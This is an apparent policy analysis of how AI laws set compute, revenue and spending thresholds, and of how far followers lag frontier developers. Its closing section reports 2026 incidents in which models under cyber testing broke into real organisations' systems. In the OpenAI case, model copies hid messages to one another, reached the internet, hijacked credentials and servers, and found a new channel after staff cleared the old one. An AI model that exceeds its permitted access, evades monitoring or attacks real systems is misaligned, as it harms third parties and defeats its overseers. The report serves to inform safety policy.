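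A developer-level trigger adds little if the duties behind it have their own compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoided this by proposing that both the trigger and the duties focus on the company's procedures and activities.

### Who can change the thresholds

All of these laws and bills allow for their thresholds going out of date, but they differ in who can change the thresholds and in which direction.

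| Law or bill | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Up or down | When needed to reflect the state of the art |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Yearly advice, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |

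The European law also allows exceptions for individual models. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it can consider benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of users. This power to designate models, which the American texts do not give regulators, lets the Commission deal with an efficient or distilled model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

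The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in training costs, and inflation. But the bill allows the thresholds only to be increased, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

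Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP just after the bill becomes law, and efficiency triples each year. After about eight months, developers could reach the same capability with less than 10^26 FLOP. By the first two-year review, they would need only 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An official following the bill's criteria would want a threshold near that figure, but could only keep the existing one or raise it. The gap in coverage would last until Congress amended the law.

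In the meantime, the bill's ban on new state obligations would probably stop states from requiring transparency reports for smaller models.

The power to raise thresholds is more useful for the bill's revenue and spending tests, which mostly come to cover too many developers over time. The leaders' budgets are quickly outgrowing the $1 billion threshold, so an official may well need to raise it. The sponsors presumably left out the power to lower thresholds to reassure small developers that the agency would not keep extending its reach. A narrower limit could give the same reassurance by letting the official lower the compute threshold only for developers that already pass the size test.

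If the official raised the compute threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a company whose largest training run had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP would stop being a frontier developer, even if it was still selling the resulting model.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the Assembly analysis. The legislature replaced this power with yearly advice from the California Department of Technology, which took public comments until June 2026. In comments on the draft of California's frontier policy report, LawAI had recommended that laws state their purpose, require periodic reviews and name an updater with the necessary information and expertise. California's law states its purpose and requires reviews, but its expert body, the Department of Technology, can only recommend changes.

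The department will probably recommend raising the threshold too. The statute tells it to recommend updates so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That frontier keeps advancing, but the law defines catastrophic risk as a fixed amount of harm. A department that followed the frontier would recommend a threshold that excludes new models which are still dangerous but no longer among the most advanced.

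The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria favour tests based on firm size, because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run and auditors can confirm it. Training compute gives developers as much notice but is harder for outsiders to check, and capability tests give the least notice.

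### Anthropic's draft bill and the 10^25 line

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Most of the critics quoted in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) thought the bill was too weak. They objected that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model, and that the bill set no standards for outside evaluators. Hashim (2026) added in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would override state laws on frontier AI and leave Congress as the only route to stronger rules.

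David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the bill covered too much. In a post on X, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

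The argument resumed on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that Democrats would take control of Congress in January and might try to pass a bill. Sacks replied to Amodei the same day that the leading models were about 100 times above the 10^25 cutoff. According to EconoTimes, he argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small developers could.

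How far the objection holds depends on whether the draft also has a size test. Anthropic had published the ideas behind the draft in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the leaked draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, but noted that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The draft therefore probably kept the size test, though his description doesn't establish that it did.

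Without a size test, Sacks would be right. At September 2026 rental prices for H100s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $23 million, which many start-ups can afford. Forecasts of well over a hundred models at that scale by the end of 2028 also support his use of "eventually".

Most of the objection fails because of the framework's size test. The framework would cover a start-up that can just afford the run only if it spent over 40 times as much every year or earned $500 million from AI. Of the four hypothetical developers, the framework would cover the big spender and the laboratory with no product, and exempt both start-ups. California's law has a higher compute threshold but still imposes basic duties on the start-up with one large run. A start-up could therefore be better off under Anthropic's framework, despite its lower threshold, than under California's law.

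Some start-ups would still qualify. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED countered that a handful of promising start-ups might meet it, because building a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. But the law is meant to cover companies that spend over $1 billion a year to compete at the frontier, however young they are.

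The framework is harder to apply to a company that sells AI applications. Such a company might earn $600 million a year from a product built on an open-weight model that it fine-tuned but another developer trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The framework applies to developers that "develop AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP", which leaves unclear whether the original developer's compute counts. If it did, Sacks would have a fair complaint. A drafter could settle this by copying California's condition that the developer itself must have used the compute.

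A lower compute threshold also makes a joint trigger last longer. Moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP keeps a dangerous capability covered at large companies for about two more years if efficiency triples each year, or about one more year if it rises tenfold each year. The size test keeps the lower threshold from burdening small companies. The framework recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests a capability threshold if the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

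The framework also covers the small models of large developers better. Its risk reports, due every six months, would cover every model a developer offers to outside customers and any substantially riskier models it uses internally.

### Other ways to write the trigger

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), in the online law publication *Harvard JOLT Digest*, lists benchmark scores, revenue, number of users, type of use and number of parameters as other ways to sort models. Legislators could use these measures alone or change how they combine them with compute.

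An **either-or trigger** covers a developer that meets any one of several tests. It misses a developer only if every test does, but it also covers every developer that any test wrongly includes. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave as examples thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, either of which would be enough. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which the state laws and the FRONTIER Act leave in their lowest tier.

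By June 2026 Anthropic had raised its revenue threshold fivefold and kept its spending threshold at $1 billion. Anthropic may have made the change only to match California's law, but it fits the evidence that revenue thresholds go out of date faster than spending thresholds.

An either-or trigger based on compute or firm size would cover three of the four invented developers, all but the small start-up. It would keep working over time in a law meant mainly to avoid missing anyone, but not in one meant for a handful of companies, because cheaper chips would bring more developers in through the compute test each year.

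A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. The country has about 340 million people, so even a developer that reached everyone would have only about 14 times the threshold. Revenue and training compute have no such ceiling. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger. A developer could reach the threshold with a weak but popular chatbot, and would have no users if it kept a very powerful model for internal use.

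**Thresholds relative to the leader.** A compute threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run keeps the number of covered models steady, but it stops covering some models that remain dangerous. Legislators could apply the same idea to spending and cover any company that spends at least a tenth as much on AI research as the largest spender. With OpenAI as the reference, the threshold would have risen from $780 million for 2024 to $1.92 billion for 2025 without an amendment.

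Other companies, however, would need to know the leader's spending to work out whether the rules applied to them, and that figure can stay private for a year or more. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and announce the threshold each year. A company that spent $1 billion each year would still have lost its duties in the second year, even though the same money bought more capability.

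A trigger based on what a model can do would in principle never need updating for better algorithms or cheaper chips. An early version of SB 1047 came close to this by also covering models expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the standard was the performance of a 2024 model, so the capability level was fixed while the compute needed to reach it could fall. But no deployed model had reached 10^26 FLOP by then, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that did not exist.

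The model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, defined danger in its text and used training compute as a temporary proxy for it. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the bill's medium-concern tier covered systems with a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks. Any system trained with at least 10^24 FLOP would initially fall into that tier or a higher one. A regulator could later replace this threshold without changing its purpose.

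A capability trigger gives developers a reason not to test their models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every company above a spending threshold to have outsiders test all its models, including the small ones, and by imposing stricter duties on any model that shows dangerous capabilities. This arrangement would stay useful as long as the spending threshold and the tests did, and neither depends on how much compute went into a model. It would not cover models from companies below the threshold, which no one would have to test.

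The White House accord of September 2026 uses no thresholds, because its voluntary commitments apply to the companies that signed them. A list of names has no borderline cases, and its coverage doesn't shift as compute use and training costs change, but it leaves out every new developer until someone adds it. It also needs rules for mergers, since a list from 2025 would have named xAI, which became part of SpaceX in early 2026.

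Congress has sometimes named companies in binding laws. In 2024 it named TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, in a statute that also let the president add other companies controlled by foreign adversaries. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person or company without a trial, and ByteDance argued that the statute did so. A federal appeals court rejected the argument because it didn't consider the law a punishment. A law that imposed safety duties on named AI developers would probably survive a similar challenge.

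A regulator with the power to designate companies could in principle keep such a list current. The Dodd-Frank Act let a council of American regulators place large financial companies that were not banks under Federal Reserve supervision. Between 2013 and 2014 the council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. By October 2018 none remained on the list. MetLife had successfully challenged its designation in court, and the council had released the other three, two after they sold large parts of their business.

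## Whether frontier capability stays with the largest developers

Whether the largest firms remain the main source of frontier risk depends partly on who reaches new capabilities first, and by how much. Discussions of this often confuse three quantities. The lag is the number of months between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing elsewhere. The capability gap is how much better the leading model is at a given time. The third quantity is the number of firms at the frontier. If progress speeds up, a rival that stays four months behind faces a growing capability gap. The same firm could also reach every new capability first with a lag of four months.

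### Who has led since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130 in mid-2024, and OpenAI's o1 had overtaken it by the end of that year. The table gives the best scores since then, from data published by Epoch AI.

| By the end of | Highest score | Best score from another developer | Best score from a Chinese developer |
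|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI o3, 147.3 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.7 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version), 142.2 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | Google Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 |
| May 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Google Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | Moonshot Kimi K2.6, 151.6 |

Google also led for about three weeks in late 2025 and two weeks in early 2026. These data stop in May, but a July comparison suggests Anthropic was then at or near the top. Moonshot published results for its new Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

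Few firms have models that score close to the leader's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had models within five points of the top score, and Meta joined them by May 2026. In early 2025, Caputo expected many more companies to produce frontier models if larger pretraining runs stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Developers have since moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning and reasoning, but the group near the top has hardly grown. Using the same index, Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States.

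The group of developers just behind the frontier is larger and changes more than the group at it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. A legislator who wants to cover whoever reaches the frontier first has a short and fairly stable list of companies to follow, but the list is much longer if the law is meant to cover everyone within a year of the frontier.

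### Computing power by firm

The leaders also use far more computing power than almost anyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval | Share of the five developers' total |
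|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years. The ranking of developers by computing power has probably changed since then, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

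Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated, though OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, a falling share, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

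Even so, the leading developers do not control most AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. Its estimates imply a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the world total, could do that in about five months. A rich newcomer could therefore rent enough chips for one frontier-sized run, though knowing what to train is harder.

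### What experiments cost

Developers use most of their research compute on experiments to find out what to train. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that even MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the smaller Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $17 billion. Roughly half of its compute went to research and training. If experiments took most of that half, they cost OpenAI several billion dollars that year.

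Individual discoveries can be far cheaper. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from the models' predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments and recorded how much hardware the researchers had. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost less than $60 today at $2 per H100-hour.

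A quarter of the improvements took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to perform the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run. Some still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory needs among many chips, for example, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which discoveries a cap on computing would have prevented. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked about half of them, as would limiting each research team to eight H100s. Both figures may overstate the effect, since researchers under a cap would have tried to use less compute.

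However, the cost is rising. Among improvements that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the median for these improvements would be about 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $1.4 million at the same rental price. A company with a $100 million research budget could still afford dozens of such projects.

This is good evidence that a small team can invent something valuable, but weaker evidence that it can keep up with the largest developers in every area. Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, so the totals leave out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. The sample also excludes post-training and everything that closed developers keep secret. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.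 A developer with less compute may have the next good idea, but it can't test as many ideas at the scale where some of them begin to help.

### Research with unreleased models

The largest developers may also gain from having the best models first. A company can have an unreleased model write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next model. If this speeds up research, the company gets its next model sooner, and that model may speed up research further. Competitors can use only the older models the company has chosen to sell, and can afford to run fewer copies.

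Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, and the leader's own models make its research 1.5 times as fast while the follower's speed stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 18 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made 12, so the gap has grown from four months of old-pace progress to ten. The time lag has grown much less, from four months to 6.7, because the leader covered those ten months of progress at its faster pace.

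In April 2026 Ho thought these research gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Epoch AI has since found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Large-scale experiments still take time and chips, however quickly a model writes the code for them. Competitors will also get some of the gain when the company releases a better product, because they can buy access to it and work out what changed.

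A company can keep its most capable models internal, which is the strongest reason to expect greater concentration. This also makes public measurements less reliable, because comparisons of released models can't detect a lead held in unreleased ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Most measurements of frontier lag use open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely and which mostly come from smaller developers than the leaders. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025.

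The table lists this alongside newer measurements. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in mathematics, science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and cyber skills. The cyber figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

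| Basis of comparison | Open-weight model | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capabilities index | Best available each day | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| US government tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| British government cyber tests | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities index | Zhipu GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
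| Earlier frontier scores | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Earlier frontier scores | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American leaders, but on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared 17 benchmarks and also found a longer lag on private ones (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). The private figures are probably more accurate, because developers tune models for public tests.

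The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings. Requiring an outright higher score would lengthen the average lag from four months to six.

Some models that run on ordinary hardware are not far behind these. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is consistent with that finding. Its 35 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes at four bits each, which fits on a high-end gaming card. In Epoch's 2026 data it scored 144.9, a little below OpenAI's o3 from ten months earlier.

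### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This figure is hard to interpret because the size of the gap depends heavily on how difficult the test is. On the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 78 and 44.

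CAISI also combines its results into a single rating, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds were about 14 times as high.

The frontier rose by about 12 points on Epoch AI's index in the year to April 2026. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points was worth about eight months of progress, twice the headline lag of four months. The gap between the best American and Chinese models in the earlier table grew from about 5 points to nearly 8 in eleven months, though each score has an uncertainty of several points.

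Kimi K3 looks much closer to the best American models on some tests than on others. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41, and K3 on none.

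No one can measure the lag for a capability until a follower has matched it. UK AISI notes that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber capability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer makes a breakthrough, such as training models to reason, and jumps ahead until others work out how it was done. An average lag measured late in a cycle will look short, and one measured just after a breakthrough may leave out the new capability. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts renewed claims that the gap has never been smaller.

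### Chinese developers with less compute

Chinese developers offer the best test of whether a company can stay near the frontier without the leaders' resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show similar gaps.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 147.4 |
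| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146.5 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4's score five months after Grok 4's release, using about 120 times less training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score in less than six months, using about 11 times less. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

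Both Chinese models are below Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as is DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24. Unless the European Commission designates such models individually, its compute threshold misses some of the most capable open-weight models in the world.

One possible source of this efficiency is distillation, which Ho estimates probably saves several times the compute, but not ten times. Followers also copy methods that are published or that they can guess, and they can move faster once they know that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, and a follower that learned every secret on release day would still need months to train its own model. Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference.

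Since 2023, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It is unclear how this lag will change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and action against distillation. But Chinese firms can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, so they can use more than the 5 percent of world compute that they own.

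These cases are evidence against using training compute to identify capable developers. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the largest firms reach new capabilities first, because no Chinese model has yet led the index and some of the Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, are large companies themselves. But DeepSeek and Moonshot show that a developer much smaller than the leaders can stay within a year of them.

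### Training without a large data centre

Small developers might also try to pool their chips. Ordinary training requires thousands of chips to exchange updates after every step, so companies put them in one place with very fast connections. With a decentralised method such as DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. This needs far less communication, so it can work over the internet.

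In late 2024, a project called INTELLECT-1 used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using chips on several continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.06% of California's threshold. None of the models that led Epoch AI's index was trained on such a network.

Decentralised training doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a large enough run would still exceed a compute threshold. But the run would be harder to notice and might have no single developer. If 200 groups each contributed $5 million of computing, the project would cost $1 billion, but no member would come near a spending threshold unless the law treated the network as one firm.

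In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers several ways to detect such projects. Governments could limit the total memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. These measures target hardware and networks, and a trigger based on firm size can't replace them. Such projects may create a gap in the law in the future, but for now they are much less pressing than the followers that train in ordinary data centres.

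### The argument that diminishing returns close the gap

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues predict that a leader's advantage over a "meek" developer with a fixed $1,000 budget will eventually fade. Besides 3.57-fold yearly growth in the leader's spending, they assume that chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, that better methods multiply its effect by 2.8, and that both developers get the full benefit. If both start with the same compute C, then after *t* years

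meek developer's effective compute = C × 3.92^t

leader's effective compute = C × 14^t

The table shows each model's prediction error above the floor, calculated with their scaling law and expressed as a percentage of its starting value. The last column gives the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the meek developer has now.

| Years | Meek developer's error | Leader's error | Gap | Lag |
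|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 44 | 21 | 1.0 year |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4.8 years |

The meek developer's capability gap shrinks after about the third year even though its lag in time keeps growing, because each year of lag makes less difference. Measurements of lag in months therefore can't confirm or refute this argument.

The assumption that the leaders' spending would grow 3.57-fold a year has held up well. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

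The assumption of a constant budget does not fit the developers close behind. DeepSeek's training compute nearly tripled between V3 in December 2024 and V4 Pro in April 2026. One would expect followers whose resources also grow to stay a steady few months behind, so such a lag is not evidence that a developer spending $1,000 a year will catch up.

Developers don't share every improvement. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secret methods and private data could greatly slow a developer with a limited compute budget. In their model, that developer still eventually closes the gap with the largest developers on a measure with a ceiling, as long as developers share some of their progress.

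Prediction error is harder to defend as the measure of capability. In 2026 developers sell models that carry out long tasks, and they train them partly by reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues had set aside as uncertain. Fogelson and colleagues cite work finding that general capability, as measured by Epoch AI's index, rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Such a measure has no floor or ceiling, and the gap between the leader and a developer with a constant budget would then grow by the same amount every year. On that index, the gap has so far stayed the same or widened. This fits the prediction of a growing gap better than convergence, but two years of data on followers with growing budgets can't settle the question.

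Gundlach and colleagues also predicted that people who only run models, on a fixed inference budget, would catch up much faster than developers with a fixed training budget, because they benefit from cheaper chips and from smaller models that do the work of larger ones. The evidence supports this prediction better, since models that fit on consumer hardware match frontier models within about a year. But large companies trained many of those smaller models, so the result shows that access to capable models spreads faster than the ability to train them.

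Even full convergence might leave the same firms ahead. Fogelson and colleagues note that when a reward goes to whoever ranks first, a tiny advantage is enough to win it every time. Similarly, a law concerned with the first appearance of a dangerous capability needs to cover the developers that reach it first, even if others soon follow. But the leaders' advantage depends on money. If customers stopped paying more for better models, companies might stop raising their compute budgets, and it would become harder to predict which developers would get there first.

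### Large developers abroad

A regulator may have little power over a developer that meets its size test. Alibaba's revenue is well above California's threshold. If it trains a model in China and publishes the weights, California can demand a risk framework and incident reports, but its officials can't inspect the training site. They would have more influence over an American subsidiary, or over cloud companies in the United States that host the model.

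A compute threshold has the same weakness, so the weakness is no reason to prefer a compute threshold. If anything, a foreign regulator can establish a listed company's size more easily than its training compute, because the company publishes its accounts. With either measure, the regulator would still need the power to enforce a duty.

Governments can learn something about open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. For example, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips. But it could do this only after DeepSeek had published the weights, and by then no regulator could recall them.

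American legislators have had jurisdiction over every company that has led the index since 2023. All of these companies are foreign to European regulators, whose influence rests mainly on the companies' wish to sell in Europe. A developer that keeps its best model for its own use in California might have no obligations under EU law for that model, however large the developer is.

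## Dangerous capabilities that spread behind the frontier

The largest firms reach new capabilities first, but they aren't the main source of every risk. Some risks arise at the frontier. A developer may not know what its newest model can do, may lose control of it during training or internal use, or may let someone steal its weights or the methods behind them. The leading firms are almost by definition the main source of these risks. Other risks begin at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon or to break into a company's network, and persist however common that level becomes. The leading firms are the main source of those risks only until others catch up.

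Many frontier risks depend on how a company is run as well as on its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither is very dangerous alone, but they might be dangerous together. They also note that if a developer uses a misaligned model (one that pursues something its developer did not intend) to train its successors or watch for intruders, one failure can spread through everything the company does.

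### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 four of the largest developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Developer | Systems entered | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
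| Anthropic | Three organisations in three incidents, and third parties in a fourth | Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and the fourth in September |
| Meta | One company | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | The Wall Street Journal reported it, and Google confirmed it on 18 September |

The OpenAI case went furthest. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was caused mainly by a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing whether copies of the model, working separately, could exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The copies discovered that an internal service for supplying software packages let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found exposed Hugging Face credentials.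 Others combined these with previously unknown software flaws to take over servers and look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, the day the copies gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what these signs meant. Staff cleared the messages while rebuilding the service, and the copies soon found another way to leave messages.

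The incidents at the other three companies had a simpler cause. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that they all involved tests run by the same outside evaluator, Irregular. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment, but it was connected to the internet by mistake. Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error, and a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had.

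It is less clear how much the models were to blame. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the company's first three cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had been told that it had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems had run it. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about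 30 percent for two newer models.

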